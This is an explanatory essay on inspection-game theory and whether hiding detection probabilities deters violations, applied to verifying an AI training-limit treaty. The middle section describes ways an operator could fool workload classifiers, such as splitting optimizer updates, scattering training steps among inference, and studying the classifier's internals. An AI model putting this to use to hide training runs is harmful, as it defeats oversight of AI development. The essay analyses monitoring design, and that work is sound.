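# Does hiding how well violations can be detected deter them? Inspection games with an unknown detection probability

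## What is an inspection game, and what might the inspected party not know?

An inspection game is a game-theoretic model of the contest between an inspector, who checks compliance with a rule, and an inspectee, who stands to gain by breaking it. The inspector cannot look everywhere, and each side must consider what the other will do. The inspector can publish how well its detection methods work or keep that secret. Avenhaus and Krieger's *Inspection Games over Time* (2020) gives nuclear safeguards, auditing, pollution control and ticket checks on trains as examples. It takes its statement of the inspector's aim, to deter violations "by the risk of early detection", from a 1972 text on nuclear safeguards.

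Inspectors would have to choose whether to publish or hide how well they can detect violations under a treaty that permits running AI models but limits training them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts such a treaty. It bans training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, puts runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ under supervision, and allows continued use of existing models. It lists several ways to check chip use, from resident inspectors to power measurements, and leaves the choice among them to the treaty's technical body. That body would also have to decide how much to tell member states about the detectors in their data centres. The treaty is hypothetical, and political conditions are unfavourable. In September 2026 President Trump rejected a slowdown in AI development on the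 grounds that America must stay ahead of China (Hsiao, *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*, 2026).

Training produces a model by adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, over a very large number of small steps. Inference means running the finished model to get answers, without changing the weights. The same chips can do either, so an inspector who has counted the chips still does not know whether the owner is keeping to the treaty. The computations differ, however. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, divide a training step into three phases: a forward pass, in which the model computes an output; a backward pass, which works out how each weight contributed to the error; and an optimizer update, which changes the weights. Inference has only the forward pass.

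A workload classifier uses this difference to infer from physical or hardware signals whether a chip is training a model, running one, or doing something else. The classifier in Rahman and Tajdari's *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses nine readings, taken a second apart, that NVIDIA chips already report, including power draw, temperature, memory use and clock speed. None of these reveals the model or its data. The chip's owner controls the software that reports such readings and could fake them, so Gargiulo and Kulp instead clamped a probe around the chip's power supply, where the optimizer update leaves a recognisable trace. The backward pass is also hard to hide because it takes about twice the arithmetic of the forward pass, which uses more energy.

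Rahman and Tajdari's classifier gives a probability that the chip is training, and its operator picks the cut-off above which it raises an alarm. A lower cut-off catches more hidden training but also produces more false alarms, in which the detector flags a compliant inspectee as a violator. The method depends on training and inference looking different, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that this difference may shrink as the two kinds of work converge.

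### The basic game

Inspection games came out of arms control. Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, asked how an inspector with a fixed number of inspections should spread them over a larger number of events, such as seismic tremors that might be secret nuclear tests. Later versions are more elaborate, but the basic game fits in a table with four cells.

The inspector decides whether to inspect. The inspectee decides, without knowing the inspector's decision, whether to violate a rule. The inspectee gets 0 if it complies, gains g from an undetected violation, and loses L from a detected one. Suppose the inspector loses 1 by inspecting, 10 from an undetected violation, and 4 in all from a detected one, because the rule has still failed to prevent it. Suppose also, for now, that an inspection never misses a violation.

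| | Inspectee complies | Inspectee violates |
|---|---|---|
| **Inspector inspects** | inspectee 0, inspector −1 | inspectee −L, inspector −4 |
| **Inspector stays away** | inspectee 0, inspector 0 | inspectee g, inspector −10 |

In every cell of this table, one side would gain by switching its action. If the inspectee complies, the inspector would rather save the cost of inspecting. If the inspector doesn't inspect, the inspectee would rather violate. If the inspectee violates, the inspector would rather inspect, and if the inspector inspects, the inspectee would rather comply. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither side can gain by changing its own alone. This game usually has none in pure strategies, which fix one action for certain. It does have one if inspections cost nothing, because the inspector can then always inspect and the inspectee always complies. It also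 has one if the detector is so poor that the inspectee gains by violating even under constant inspection, in which case the inspectee always violates.

Between those extremes both sides have to mix, that is, choose at random with particular probabilities. Each probability is the one that leaves the other side indifferent between its two actions, since a side with a clear preference would stop randomising. Take the inspectee first. If it faces a detection probability d, a violation brings it g with probability 1 − d and costs it L with probability d, so the expected payoff from violating is

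(1 − d)g − dL.

Compliance brings 0. The two are equal when g = d(g + L), which gives

d = g/(g + L).

This is the deterrence threshold, the lowest detection probability at which the inspected party no longer gains by violating. It matches the general formula for the inspector's equilibrium probability in von Stengel's *Recursive Inspection Games* (2016) when compliance is worth zero. With g = L = 1, the inspector in the table inspects half the time.

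The inspector's payoffs determine how often the inspectee violates in equilibrium. If the inspectee violates with probability q, the inspector's expected payoff is −(1 − q) − 4q from inspecting and −10q from not inspecting. These are equal at q = 1/7, so the inspectee violates one time in seven, and the inspector's average payoff is −10/7, or about −1.43.

The violation rate of one in seven does not depend on g or L, so doubling the penalty would not lower it. A heavier penalty only allows the inspector to inspect less often, while the inspectee keeps violating at the same rate. In the simultaneous game, inspection limits violations but never eliminates them.

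### From inspections to detection

Because real inspections miss some violations, the detection probability is the chance that an inspection takes place times the chance that it reveals the violation. If an inspector inspects 80% of the time with a method that catches three violations in four, the detection probability is 0.6. An inspector can make up for a mediocre detector by inspecting more often, but if the detector's catch rate is below g/(g + L), violation is profitable even under constant inspection.

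The threshold depends only on the ratio of gain to loss. If the loss from being caught is nine times the gain from a successful violation, a detection probability of 10% is enough to deter. If the loss is only a quarter of the gain, the inspector needs 80%. The second case may be more realistic for states and AI. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) allows that a large enough lead in frontier AI might give its owner a lasting and decisive advantage, and it is hard to think of a penalty that would outweigh that. All the numbers that follow depend on g and L, which an inspector rarely knows for the party it is watching.

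Daley's account of the nuclear test ban talks in early 1963 illustrates both factors of the product. Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, and Washington asked for seven. Seismographs could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the two governments were negotiating how many inspections would make up for a weak detector. Both figures were political judgments about how much doubt a government could accept, and neither came from a technical expert. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

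### Announcing the inspections

The table assumed that both sides move without knowing the other's plan. In *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*, Maschler (1966) instead lets the inspector announce its mixed strategy in advance. The inspectee cannot do the same, because it has already promised to comply and cannot openly declare that it intends to break that promise. Later authors call this arrangement inspector leadership, and the inspector is bound by the strategy it announces.

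If the inspector in the table, with g = L = 1, announces that it will inspect with a probability just above one half, the inspectee complies, because complying yields a certain 0 and violating yields an expected payoff slightly below 0. Violations, which occurred one time in seven in the simultaneous game, stop. The inspector's average loss falls from 1.43 to about 0.5, which is the cost of its inspections. The inspectee is no worse off, since its expected payoff was also 0 in the simultaneous game. Von Stengel proves the general result that the leading inspector commits to the same inspection probability it would have used anyway, and gains because the inspectee never violates instead of sometimes violating.

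The inspector cannot get this result without committing itself. If it knew that the inspectee was complying, it would save the cost of inspecting, and the inspectee would foresee this and again have reason to violate. Commitment obliges the inspector to keep making inspections that each look like a waste of money. A bare statement of intent would not be enough, so von Stengel imagines a "roulette wheel", a randomising device with odds that the inspectee can verify, which decides each time whether the inspector goes in. In Avenhaus and Okada (1992), *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, the inspector instead notifies the inspectee of its safeguards procedures beforehand.

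Leadership cannot always prevent violations when inspections can run out. Suppose the inspector has one inspection to use over three periods, the inspectee can see when it happens and plans at most one violation, and g = L. By von Stengel's formulas, the inspector should inspect in the first period with probability 25%, in the second with 25% and in the third with 50%. The inspectee complies as long as the inspection is still to come. Probabilities below one half are enough to deter it in the first two periods because the inspection may soon be used up, which makes waiting attractive. Half the time the inspection is used before the last period, and the inspectee then violates without risk of detection.

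In Maschler's model, the inspector gains by announcing how often it will inspect, but both sides already know what an inspection can detect, so the result is not a general argument for openness. The announcement deters violations if the announced frequency times the catch rate is above the threshold, but if the product is below it, the inspectee learns that violating is worthwhile.

### Three things the inspectee may not know

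Even under Maschler's scheme, the most open anyone has proposed, the inspector publishes the odds of an inspection but not whether one will happen on a given day. The inspector has to keep this secret, because an inspectee who knew the dates would violate on the other days. How long the inspectee remains uncertain depends on the kind of inspection. Avenhaus and Krieger distinguish on-site visits, which the inspectee sees and can count, from remote or instrumental surveillance, which it may not notice.

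The inspected party may also not know how likely an inspection is to catch a violation. A data-centre operator may know that sensors monitor its chips around the clock but not whether they would detect a disguised training run. For a workload classifier, the detection probability depends on the cut-off the inspector has chosen, the hardware, and how well the operator hides the work. The dispute over secrecy is mostly about this unknown probability.

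The inspectee may also not know which features of the signal the detector uses. Learning them would reveal little about its current odds of being caught, but would help it lower those odds. An operator who knows that the classifier relies on the trace of the optimizer update can split the update into pieces, or scatter a few training steps among long stretches of inference. Such tricks slow the training down, but some work. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier was right 98% of the time overall but caught only about 43% of runs in its hardest case, where the evader had studied the classifier's internals.

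An inspector can publish one of these facts and withhold the others, for example by publishing the catch rate but hiding the features. The forum post *whitebox evasion is the baseline for gpu workload* proposes a different split for AI treaties, in which the measurements and the algorithm are public but the timetable and the choice of samples are secret. It argues that states which distrust each other will accept only a detector that both can examine, so any agreement would require letting the inspectee know the features. Rahman and Tajdari had described such knowledge as a disaster, something a developer would have to steal. Whether secrecy deters therefore depends on what is secret. Hiding the timetable stops the inspectee from dodging inspections, and hiding the features stops it from dodging the detector. Hiding the catch rate does neither, and can deter only through what the inspectee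 believes.

### Risk and ambiguity

Economists distinguish risk, where a person knows the odds but not the outcome, from ambiguity, where the odds are also uncertain. With a published inspection rate of 50% and a detector of known quality, an inspectee faces risk, like someone betting on a fair coin. If the inspector keeps the catch rate secret, the inspectee faces ambiguity and must either estimate the rate or decide without an estimate.

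An inspectee that only maximizes its expected payoff averages over the detection probabilities it considers possible and treats the result like a known probability. Many people may instead show ambiguity aversion, a preference for known odds over unknown odds with the same average. If inspectees share that preference, secrecy could deter them more than the average detection probability alone would suggest. Secrecy can also deter by raising an inspectee's estimate of the detection probability. These two effects need separate arguments and evidence.

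One example with small numbers will serve for both. Let g = L = 1, so that the deterrence threshold is 0.5. The inspector monitors the chips continuously, as the draft treaty of Scher and colleagues would require, which makes the chance of inspection 1 and the detection probability equal to the catch rate. The detector is either strong, catching 90% of violations, or weak, catching 10%. The inspector knows which it has. The inspectee does not, and thinks that it is strong with probability 0.6. Its expected detection probability is then

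0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58.

Violating would give the inspectee an expected payoff of 0.42 × 1 − 0.58 × 1 = −0.16, compared with 0 for complying. An inspectee that maximizes its expected payoff therefore complies, even if it actually faces the weak detector.

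## Does secrecy deter a violator who calculates the odds correctly?

The inspectee in the example complied because it put the average detection probability at 0.58, a little above its threshold of 0.5. For an inspectee that maximizes its expected payoff and is considering a single violation, uncertainty about whether the detector catches 90% or 10% of violations is not in itself a reason to comply.

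### Only the average matters

The expected payoff from violating, (1 − d)g − dL, can be rewritten as g − d(g + L), which is a straight line in d. An inspectee that thinks the detection probability is d₁ with probability p, and d₂ otherwise, therefore expects

p[g − d₁(g + L)] + (1 − p)[g − d₂(g + L)] = g − (g + L)[pd₁ + (1 − p)d₂].

The last bracket is the average detection probability, which is the only feature of the inspectee's beliefs that affects the result. With g = L = 1, a violation is worth −0.16 if everyone knows that the detector catches 58% of violations. It is also worth −0.16 under the 60:40 mixture of 0.9 and 0.1, or if the detector is perfect with probability 0.58 and otherwise switched off.

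Ordinary risk aversion does not change this. Hernández and Neeman (2022), in *How Bayesian Persuasion Can Help Reduce Illegal Parking*, point out that a violation is a bet with only two outcomes, so once a person has valued each outcome, only their probabilities matter. Suppose a cautious inspectee feels the loss three times as keenly as the gain. The detection probability needed to deter it falls from 50% to 25%, but a published probability of 58% would still deter it exactly as well as a secret one that it believes averages 58%.

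The result depends on three assumptions. The inspectee must treat an uncertain detection probability like a known probability equal to its average, which people with ambiguity aversion do not do. The gain and the penalty must not depend on which detector it faces. The violation must be a single event that one check either reveals or misses. Under those conditions, secrecy can deter only by changing the average detection probability.

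### Pooling strong and weak detectors

Secrecy deters more violations than publishing does in this example. Publishing replaces the inspectee's estimated detection probability of 0.58 with either 0.9 or 0.1. If the detector is strong, which happens in 60% of cases, the inspectee complies. In the other 40%, it learns that the detector is weak, expects a payoff of 0.8 from violating, and violates. If the inspector publishes nothing, the inspectee complies in every case. This is called pooling. The inspectee cannot tell strong inspectors from weak ones, so the chance of facing a strong one deters it from violating even when the inspector is weak.

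Pooling can also weaken deterrence. Suppose the inspectee is more sceptical, with a prior (starting belief) of 0.3 that the detector is strong. The average detection probability is then 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34, and violating has an expected payoff of 0.32, so the inspectee violates whichever detector it faces. Strong inspectors fail to deter it because it can't tell them from weak ones. Publishing the detector's strength would have deterred violations in the 30% of cases where it is strong.

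| Share of cases in which the inspectee complies | Prior 0.6 | Prior 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector says nothing | 100% | 0% |
| Inspector publishes the catch rate | 60% | 30% |
| Inspector follows the best partly revealing rule | 100% | 60% |

Secrecy deters better than publication when the inspectee's prior is above 0.5, the point where the average detection probability equals the threshold. Below 0.5, publication deters better. The inspector therefore has to know the inspectee's prior to choose between them. If the prior is 0.45 and the inspector thinks it is 0.55, it will choose secrecy expecting full deterrence and get none.

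That sharp cutoff arises partly because there is only one inspectee, whose threshold is known. Hernández and Neeman consider a population of drivers who are tempted to park illegally and have different thresholds. If the thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, secrecy and publication deter the same share of drivers on average. At a prior of 0.6, secrecy deters the 58% of drivers with thresholds below 0.58, while publication deters 90% of drivers six times in ten and 10% otherwise, which also averages 58%. The choice matters only if thresholds bunch together. Hernández and Neeman think that most people's thresholds are in the middle and few are at the extremes. They cite laboratory choices between safe and risky bets as support, but call the shape of the real response to enforcement an empirical question. If thresholds do bunch, an inspector should keep the detection probability secret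 when its average is comfortably above the bunch and publish it when the average is below. The same mathematics covers a single inspectee whose threshold the inspector does not know, which is closer to the position of a treaty body facing one large state.

### The best partly revealing signal

With a prior of 0.3, an inspector can do better than with either silence or publication, as the bottom row of the table shows. The inspector announces a rule for sending one of two messages, "high" or "low". If its detector is strong, it always sends "high". If its detector is weak, it sends "high" with probability x and "low" otherwise.

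Only weak inspectors ever send "low", so an inspectee that receives it violates. An inspectee that receives "high" works out how likely it is that a strong inspector sent the message:

P(strong | high) = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7x).

It complies if this is at least one half, since that brings the average detection probability up to 0.5. The inspector wants x as large as possible, and the limit comes where 0.7x = 0.3, or x = 3/7. "High" then goes out with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6, and the inspectee complies each time it does. (At exactly one half it is indifferent, and a slightly smaller x would settle the matter.)

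No other rule does better. A message deters only if the inspectee thinks that at least half of the inspectors who send it are strong. Strong inspectors make up 30% of cases, so weak inspectors can send a deterring message in at most another 30%.

Hernández and Neeman's example has the same structure. A driver will park illegally unless she thinks the chance of a fine is at least one third, and the city has enough inspectors to have one nearby a quarter of the time. If the city says nothing, she always parks. If it tells her truthfully whether an inspector is near, it deters her a quarter of the time. The city does best if it sends the message "high" whenever an inspector is near and two thirds of the time when none is. When she sees "high", she puts the chance of a fine at exactly one third, so the city deters her three quarters of the time.

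All of this depends on the inspector following its rule even when it would rather not. An inspector that finds its detector is weak has to send "low" four times in seven, and each "low" invites a violation, so it would prefer to send "high" every time. If the inspectee expects it to do that, "high" carries no information, the average falls back to 0.34, and the inspectee always violates. Hernández and Neeman say that such persuasion cannot work without commitment. They think a city can commit to its rule, because journalists would notice if it cheated and it would then lose the power to deter future drivers.

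That argument suits parking better than treaties. A city sends messages on many streets and many days, so anyone can compare how often it claims "high" with how often drivers get fined. A treaty body might have only one detector and make only one announcement about it, so nobody could check a frequency. It would need an outsider, trusted by member states, who knows the true catch rate and picks the message at random. The 60% is therefore best read as an upper limit. Whether anyone believes the silence of an inspector that has not committed to a rule in advance is a separate problem.

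Hernández and Neeman also prove that the underlying uncertainty has to be real. If everyone knows that a detector catches 34% of violations, no messaging scheme will deter anyone with a threshold of 0.5.

### Splitting enforcement

An inspector can, however, create real variation in the detection probability by concentrating its visits. Suppose it can visit 34 of 100 data centres, each with a different owner, and its visits never miss a violation. If it draws the 34 from all 100, each owner faces a detection probability of 0.34 and violates. If it declares that it will draw only from a named 68, each of those owners faces 0.5 and complies, but the inspector gives up on deterring the other 32. This approach fails if one owner controls several sites, because the owner will move the forbidden work to an exempt one. Hernández and Neeman therefore recommend their methods for misconduct that does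 not easily shift elsewhere, but computing work shifts very easily.

In *Deterrence of Unwanted Behavior*, Hernández, Neeman and Zultan (2023) tested splitting on 250 participants at the University of Valencia. Each participant chose 200 times between a safe payment of 5 units and a gamble that stood for a violation. In one block of 100 choices, a yellow circle appeared every time and the gamble failed with probability 0.6. In the other block, the circle was either red or blue. The gamble always failed when the circle was red and failed with probability 1/12 when it was blue. The proportions of red and blue kept the average probability of failure close to 0.6. Participants had to learn these odds by playing. The gains and losses differed across five groups of 50.

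With the strongest temptation, a gain of 50 against a loss of 10, a participant who calculates should prefer the safe payment only once the probability of failure reaches 0.75. She should always gamble on yellow, but in the split block she should gamble only on blue, which came up 44% of the time. Splitting reduced violations from 59% of choices to about 43%. With the weakest temptation, a gain of 10 against a loss of 50, splitting raised violations from 12% to about 20%. The theory predicts the direction of both changes.

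The middle group fits less well. With 30 to gain and 30 to lose, the threshold is about 0.42, so a calculating participant complies on yellow and gambles on blue, and splitting should have done a lot of harm. But participants gambled about a third of the time in both blocks. People respond to the odds more gradually than the calculation assumes, which reduces both the benefit and the harm of splitting. Hernández and colleagues also found that the effect of splitting depended on the size of the gain, but changing the loss had no significant effect on it. The yellow circle stood for a constant 60%, not a hidden mixture of red and blue, so the experiment compares revealing the odds with a known average. It does not test how people behave when they cannot tell which odds they face.

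### When one side's gain is the other's loss

So far the measure of success has been how often the inspectee complies. An inspector might have a different goal, which would change the ranking of secrecy and disclosure.

Suppose the prior is again 0.3 and the game is zero-sum, so whatever one side gains the other loses. The inspector loses 1 from each undetected violation and gains 1 from each detected one. If the inspector says nothing, the inspectee always violates and the inspector loses 0.32 on average. Under the best signalling rule, the inspectee violates 40% of the time, always against a weak detector, and the inspector loses 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. The signal cuts violations by more than half but doesn't reduce the inspector's average loss, because in the cases where it deters, the inspector would have broken even on average. Publication is the worst policy, with a loss of 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56,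 because the inspectee then knows exactly when violating is safest.

*Information Disclosure as a Means to Security* (Rabinovich, Jiang and colleagues, 2015) shows that this holds for zero-sum games in general. An attacker can always ignore what the defender reveals, so revealing information can never lower the attacker's payoff, and in a zero-sum game it can never raise the defender's. Outside zero-sum games, the benefit of disclosure has no upper limit. In the paper's example, a ranger can guard one of four pastures, two in the mountains and two in the lowlands. Each day two rhinos graze in either the mountain pastures or the lowland pastures, slightly more often the lowland ones. The ranger knows where they are, but a poacher knows only that they are slightly more likely to be in the lowlands. The poacher gains 2 by killing a rhino, loses 1 if the ranger is there, loses 0.5 on a wasted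 trip, and gets 0 by staying at home. The ranger loses 10 for each rhino killed.

If the rhinos choose the lowlands 55% of the time and the ranger says nothing, the poacher expects a tiny profit from going to the lowlands and so goes there, which costs the ranger an average of 2.75 a day. She does better by making a public statement on every day the rhinos are in the mountains and on most days they are in the lowlands, with the proportions set so that a poacher who hears it thinks the two places equally likely. A trip is then worth nothing to the poacher, who stays at home. The ranger in effect reveals that the rhinos are in the lowlands on only the remaining 10% of days, and her average loss falls to 0.5. The ratio of the first loss to the second grows as the rhinos' choice gets closer to even. As with the parking signal, the ranger must have committed to the rule, and the poacher must know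 it.

Xu, Rabinovich and colleagues (2015), in *Exploring Information Asymmetry in Two-Stage Security Games*, use an example about air marshals to explain why poachers would let themselves be steered like this. Suppose nine marshals protect twenty identical flights. A would-be attacker who has boarded one knows there is a 45% chance that a marshal is on board and expects to gain 0.1 by attacking. The defender expects to lose 0.65. Under the best signalling rule, the captain announces a marshal on 90% of flights, including many that have none, and the attacker holds back on those. The defender's expected loss drops to 0.2, while the attacker's expected gain is still 0.1. The signal prevents only attacks on which the attacker would have broken even on average and the defender would have expected a large loss.

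Arms-control inspection looks more like this than like a zero-sum game. In the basic game, a detected violation hurts both sides because the inspector wants to prevent violations. Such an inspector has reason to reveal something about its detection capability when the inspectee initially thinks detection is unlikely, provided the inspector can commit to a disclosure policy in advance.

### Hiding resources from an attacker who will strike somewhere

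Results favour secrecy most in models where the attacker chooses where to strike but cannot choose not to attack. *Comparing Strategic Secrecy and Stackelberg Commitment in Security Games* (Guo, An and colleagues, 2017) describes a police station that covers three districts and is equally likely to have one patrol or two. An undefended attack is worth 12 in districts A and B and 2 in district C, and the game is zero-sum. The police can hide a patrol, for example by using plain clothes, but cannot fake one.

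If a station with two patrols reveals how many it has and commits to a schedule, it can reduce its expected loss to 1.5 but no further, because covering A and B more heavily would send the attacker to C. If it shows only one patrol, the attacker cannot tell whether the station has one or two. The attacker then goes to A or B, where both patrols are waiting, and the loss is zero. A station with one patrol loses 6 under either policy. The attacker knows that a station showing one patrol may have two and calculates the odds correctly, but attacking A or B is still its best choice.

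Guo and colleagues prove that in zero-sum games this kind of secrecy is never worse for the defender than public commitment. When the two sides' interests are not exactly opposed, commitment can be better. For example, if the police gain 8 by catching an attacker in district C, the station with two patrols would rather commit openly and draw the attacker there, for an expected gain of 0.5. The researchers also simulated games with twenty targets, varying how closely the two sides' payoffs opposed each other from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (zero-sum). Secrecy did better than commitment only above about 0.93.

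In this example, secrecy reduces the damage but does not deter the attacker, which strikes in every case. Hiding the patrol leads the attacker to strike in the wrong place. A treaty inspector could get a similar benefit by hiding which sites its best detectors are watching, but the example does not support the idea that hidden capability makes a state comply.

McCann and Dahan (2025), in *Inspection Games with Incomplete Information and Heterogeneous Resources*, conclude instead that the inspector gains nothing by concealing its detection rates. Their game is also zero-sum, and the smuggler cannot choose to refrain. An inspector distributes tools of differing quality, such as scanners and dog teams, among locations of limited capacity, and a smuggler distributes goods of differing value among the same locations. Neither knows exactly what the other has. The conclusion follows from an equilibrium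 they construct, in which the smuggler's strategy does not depend on how good the inspector's tools are or on what the smuggler believes about them.

The difference from the police example seems to come from the targets. Guo and colleagues' districts differ in value, so the number of patrols changes which district is best to attack. In McCann and Dahan's game, a kilogram of cocaine is worth the same in any port. The smuggler's best plan is to spread the value about as evenly as capacity allows, whether the scanner is good or poor. Information about the smuggler does help the inspector. In a case study of Californian ports, going from the greatest uncertainty about the drug shipments to none let the inspector seize an extra $20.04 million worth of drugs a year. But the model requires the smuggler to ship everything, so it can't show whether hiding detection rates would reduce the amount shipped.

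### Putting the inspectee on notice

The inspectee does have the option to comply in the arms-control model of *Putting the Other Side “On Notice” Can Induce Compliance in Arms Control* (Kilgour and Brams, 1992), which extends the case for announcing inspections to detectors that sometimes miss violations. As in Maschler's model, a binding announcement makes compliance certain, which simultaneous moves do not, and generally leaves both sides better off, as long as an inspection's chance of revealing a violation is above a certain threshold.

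The inspectee in their model knows that chance, but in the running example it can be kept secret. If each inspection costs money, the inspector wants to make only as many as it needs to deter violations. An inspector that publishes a catch rate of 90% needs to inspect about 56% of the time, since 0.56 × 0.9 is just over 0.5. One that keeps the same rate secret, with a prior of 0.6, has to inspect about 86% of the time, because the inspectee believes its catch rate is only 58%. Secrecy lets a weak inspector deter violations at all, but a strong inspector has to inspect more often because of it.

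Committing to a strategy never harms an inspector in these models, although publishing can. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2011) explains that a player that moves first can always commit to the strategy it would have used in the simultaneous game, so it does at least as well. Similarly, an inspector that can commit to any rule about what it reveals can commit to revealing nothing when silence is best. Guo and colleagues' comparison favoured secrecy in some games because their committed defender also had to show all its patrols.

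### One violation, many checks

A large training run can last for weeks, and under continuous monitoring it has to escape detection again and again. Here the neutrality result breaks down. Suppose a violation must survive ten checks. If each check independently catches it with probability 0.58, the chance of escape is 0.42¹⁰, or about 0.02%. If instead the detector is either strong or weak, with a prior of 0.6 that it is strong, the chance of escape is

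0.6 × 0.1¹⁰ + 0.4 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.14.

The average catch rate on any one check is the same for both detectors, but escaping all ten checks is about 800 times as likely with the unknown detector, because a weak detector is weak every time. A weak detector misses all ten checks with probability 35%, which accounts for nearly all of the 14% chance of escape. If d is the chance of detection on each check, the chance of surviving n checks is (1 − d)ⁿ. For two or more checks, this curve bends upwards, so its average over scattered values of d is higher than its value at the average d. Even with only two checks, the chance of escape is 33% with the unknown detector and 18% with the independent one.

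How much this matters depends on the size of the gain g relative to the loss L. A violation is worthwhile if the chance of escape is above L/(g + L). When g = L, this threshold is one half, so a 14% chance of escape still deters. Against the unknown detector, a violation becomes worthwhile when the gain is a little over six times the loss, whereas against ten independent checks the gain would have to be more than 5,800 times the loss. A government that expects a lasting advantage from a lead in AI could plausibly believe that the gain is six times the loss.

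The weak detector in the example catches some violations. If a disguise defeats a classifier completely, further checks on the same run add nothing, because the run looks the same on the tenth day as on the first. With a 40% chance that the detector is blind to the disguise, the chance of escape never falls below 40%, and violating is worthwhile once the gain from escaping exceeds one and a half times the loss from being caught. An inspector would do better to add a second detector with unrelated weaknesses than to take more readings from the first.

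None of this alone justifies publication. An inspector whose detector catches either 90% or 10% of violations cannot choose ten independent checks at 58%. It can only reveal which detector it has or keep quiet, and the pooling argument now applies to the average chance of escaping all ten checks. Suppose the gain is four times the loss, so that violating is worthwhile when the chance of escape is above 20%. Silence leaves the average chance at 14% and deters in every case, while publication fails to deter in the 40% of cases where the detector is weak. If the gain is ten times the loss, the cut-off falls to about 9%. Silence then deters nobody, while publication still deters in 60% of cases.

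These figures describe an inspectee that decides once and carries the violation to completion. An inspectee that can commit a small violation, wait, and decide again will learn each time it escapes detection, so the timing of disclosure matters as well as the amount. *Bayesian Dissuasion with Bandit Exploration* (D'Antoni, Lehrer and colleagues, 2024) analyses a two-period version in which a sender tries to dissuade someone from an act whose payoff they can discover by trying it. If the sender can observe, even imperfectly, what the person did in the first period, its best strategy involves revealing information in the second.

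## Do unknown odds frighten people more than known ones?

The argument that only the average detection probability matters assumes that an inspectee treats a secret probability like a known one with the same average. Most people do not treat unknown odds that way when they bet. Horovitz and Segal, in *The Ambiguous Nature of Ambiguity and Crime Control*, describe the standard test, which Daniel Ellsberg proposed in 1961. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 blue ones. Another holds 100 balls that are red or blue in an unknown mix. A person wins $100 by guessing the colour of a ball drawn at random. The person has no reason to expect more of either colour in the second urn, so the chance of winning looks like one half with both urns. Most people still prefer to bet on the urn with the known mix.

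A secretive inspector would be relying on the same ambiguity aversion in would-be violators.

### Planning for the worst case

The simplest model of this attitude is the worst-case rule, which economists call maxmin expected utility. The decision maker lists the probabilities they consider possible, works out what each action would be worth under each probability, and judges the action by the lowest of those values.

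In the running example, the detector catches either 90% or 10% of violations, and g = L = 1. Violating is worth 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 against the strong detector and 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 against the weak one. Complying is worth 0 in both cases, which is better than the worst result of violating, so the inspectee complies, just as it would if it knew that detection was 90% likely. Its prior doesn't matter as long as it does not rule out the strong detector. It complies when it gives the strong detector a 30% chance, where an inspectee that averages the odds violates, and it would still comply at 1%.

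An ambiguity seeker does the opposite. At the extreme, it judges each action by its best possible result, so it acts as if detection were 10% likely and violates even when it is nearly sure that the detector is strong.

| How the inspectee decides (prior 0.3) | Detection probability it acts on | Complies if the inspector says nothing | Complies if the inspector publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averages the odds | 0.34 | never | in 30% of cases |
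| Assumes the worst | 0.9 | always | in 30% of cases |
| Assumes the best | 0.1 | never | in 30% of cases |

Publication removes the ambiguity, so all three behave alike. Most real people presumably fall between the extremes. If an inspectee gives weight w to the worst case and 1 − w to the best, it acts on a detection probability of 0.9w + 0.1(1 − w), which reaches the threshold of 0.5 when w is one half. In this example, secrecy therefore deters an inspectee that leans even slightly towards pessimism, but not one that leans even slightly towards optimism.

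Fear of the worst case can deter an inspectee no more than the best detector it believes possible would. If the gain is ten times the loss, the deterrence threshold is about 0.91, and even an inspectee that assumes the strong detector will violate. It will also violate when the gain equals the loss (g = L) if its own engineers convince it that no classifier could catch more than 40% of disguised runs.

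### Ambiguous tax audits

People can evade more or less tax, so a model of tax evasion can show how much ambiguity matters as well as whether it matters. The US Internal Revenue Service keeps secret the formula it uses to pick returns for audit, and in 2002 it audited fewer than 0.6% of individual returns. In *Ambiguity About Audit Probability, Tax Compliance, and Taxpayer Welfare*, Snow and Warren ask whether this secrecy makes people declare more income.

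In this model, a taxpayer decides how much income to hide. She pays no tax on the hidden income unless she is audited, in which case she pays the tax plus a penalty. She does not know the true audit probability p, but considers a range of possible values π whose average is p. She applies a weighting function φ to each value and acts as if the audit probability were the average of φ(π). The function leaves the true probability unchanged, so φ(p) = p.

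If φ is a straight line, that average is p, and ambiguity changes nothing. If φ curves upwards, the high values of π gain more weight than the low ones lose, so an audit seems more likely as the range widens. Snow and Warren show that φ curves upwards for an ambiguity-averse taxpayer, who hides less income as ambiguity grows. For a taxpayer who likes ambiguity, φ curves downwards, and she hides more income as ambiguity grows.

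Suppose the true audit probability is 10%, and the taxpayer thinks it equally likely to be 0% or 20%. With the upward curve φ(π) = π²/p, she acts as if it were 20%. With the downward curve φ(π) = √(pπ), she acts as if it were about 7%. Suppose also that she earns 100, owes tax at 30%, pays four times the hidden tax if caught, and has logarithmic utility over money. She hides about 47 of her income if she knows the odds are 10%. When the odds are ambiguous, she hides about 16 if she is averse to ambiguity and about 56 if she likes it.

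So the effect on revenue depends on how many people are of each type. Snow and Warren cite two experiments with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a loss. In one, three quarters of the participants were averse to ambiguity, 20% were neutral and 5% liked it. In the other, nearly two thirds were averse, 30% were neutral and 9% liked it. If taxpayers like the one above were split as in the first experiment, ambiguity would cut the average amount hidden from 47 to about 24. But other studies, which fit one weighting curve to their participants' pooled answers, imply that a typical person likes ambiguity about a small chance of loss. Snow and Warren conclude that fostering uncertainty may not be an effective policy, partly because the tax authority cannot tell the types apart.

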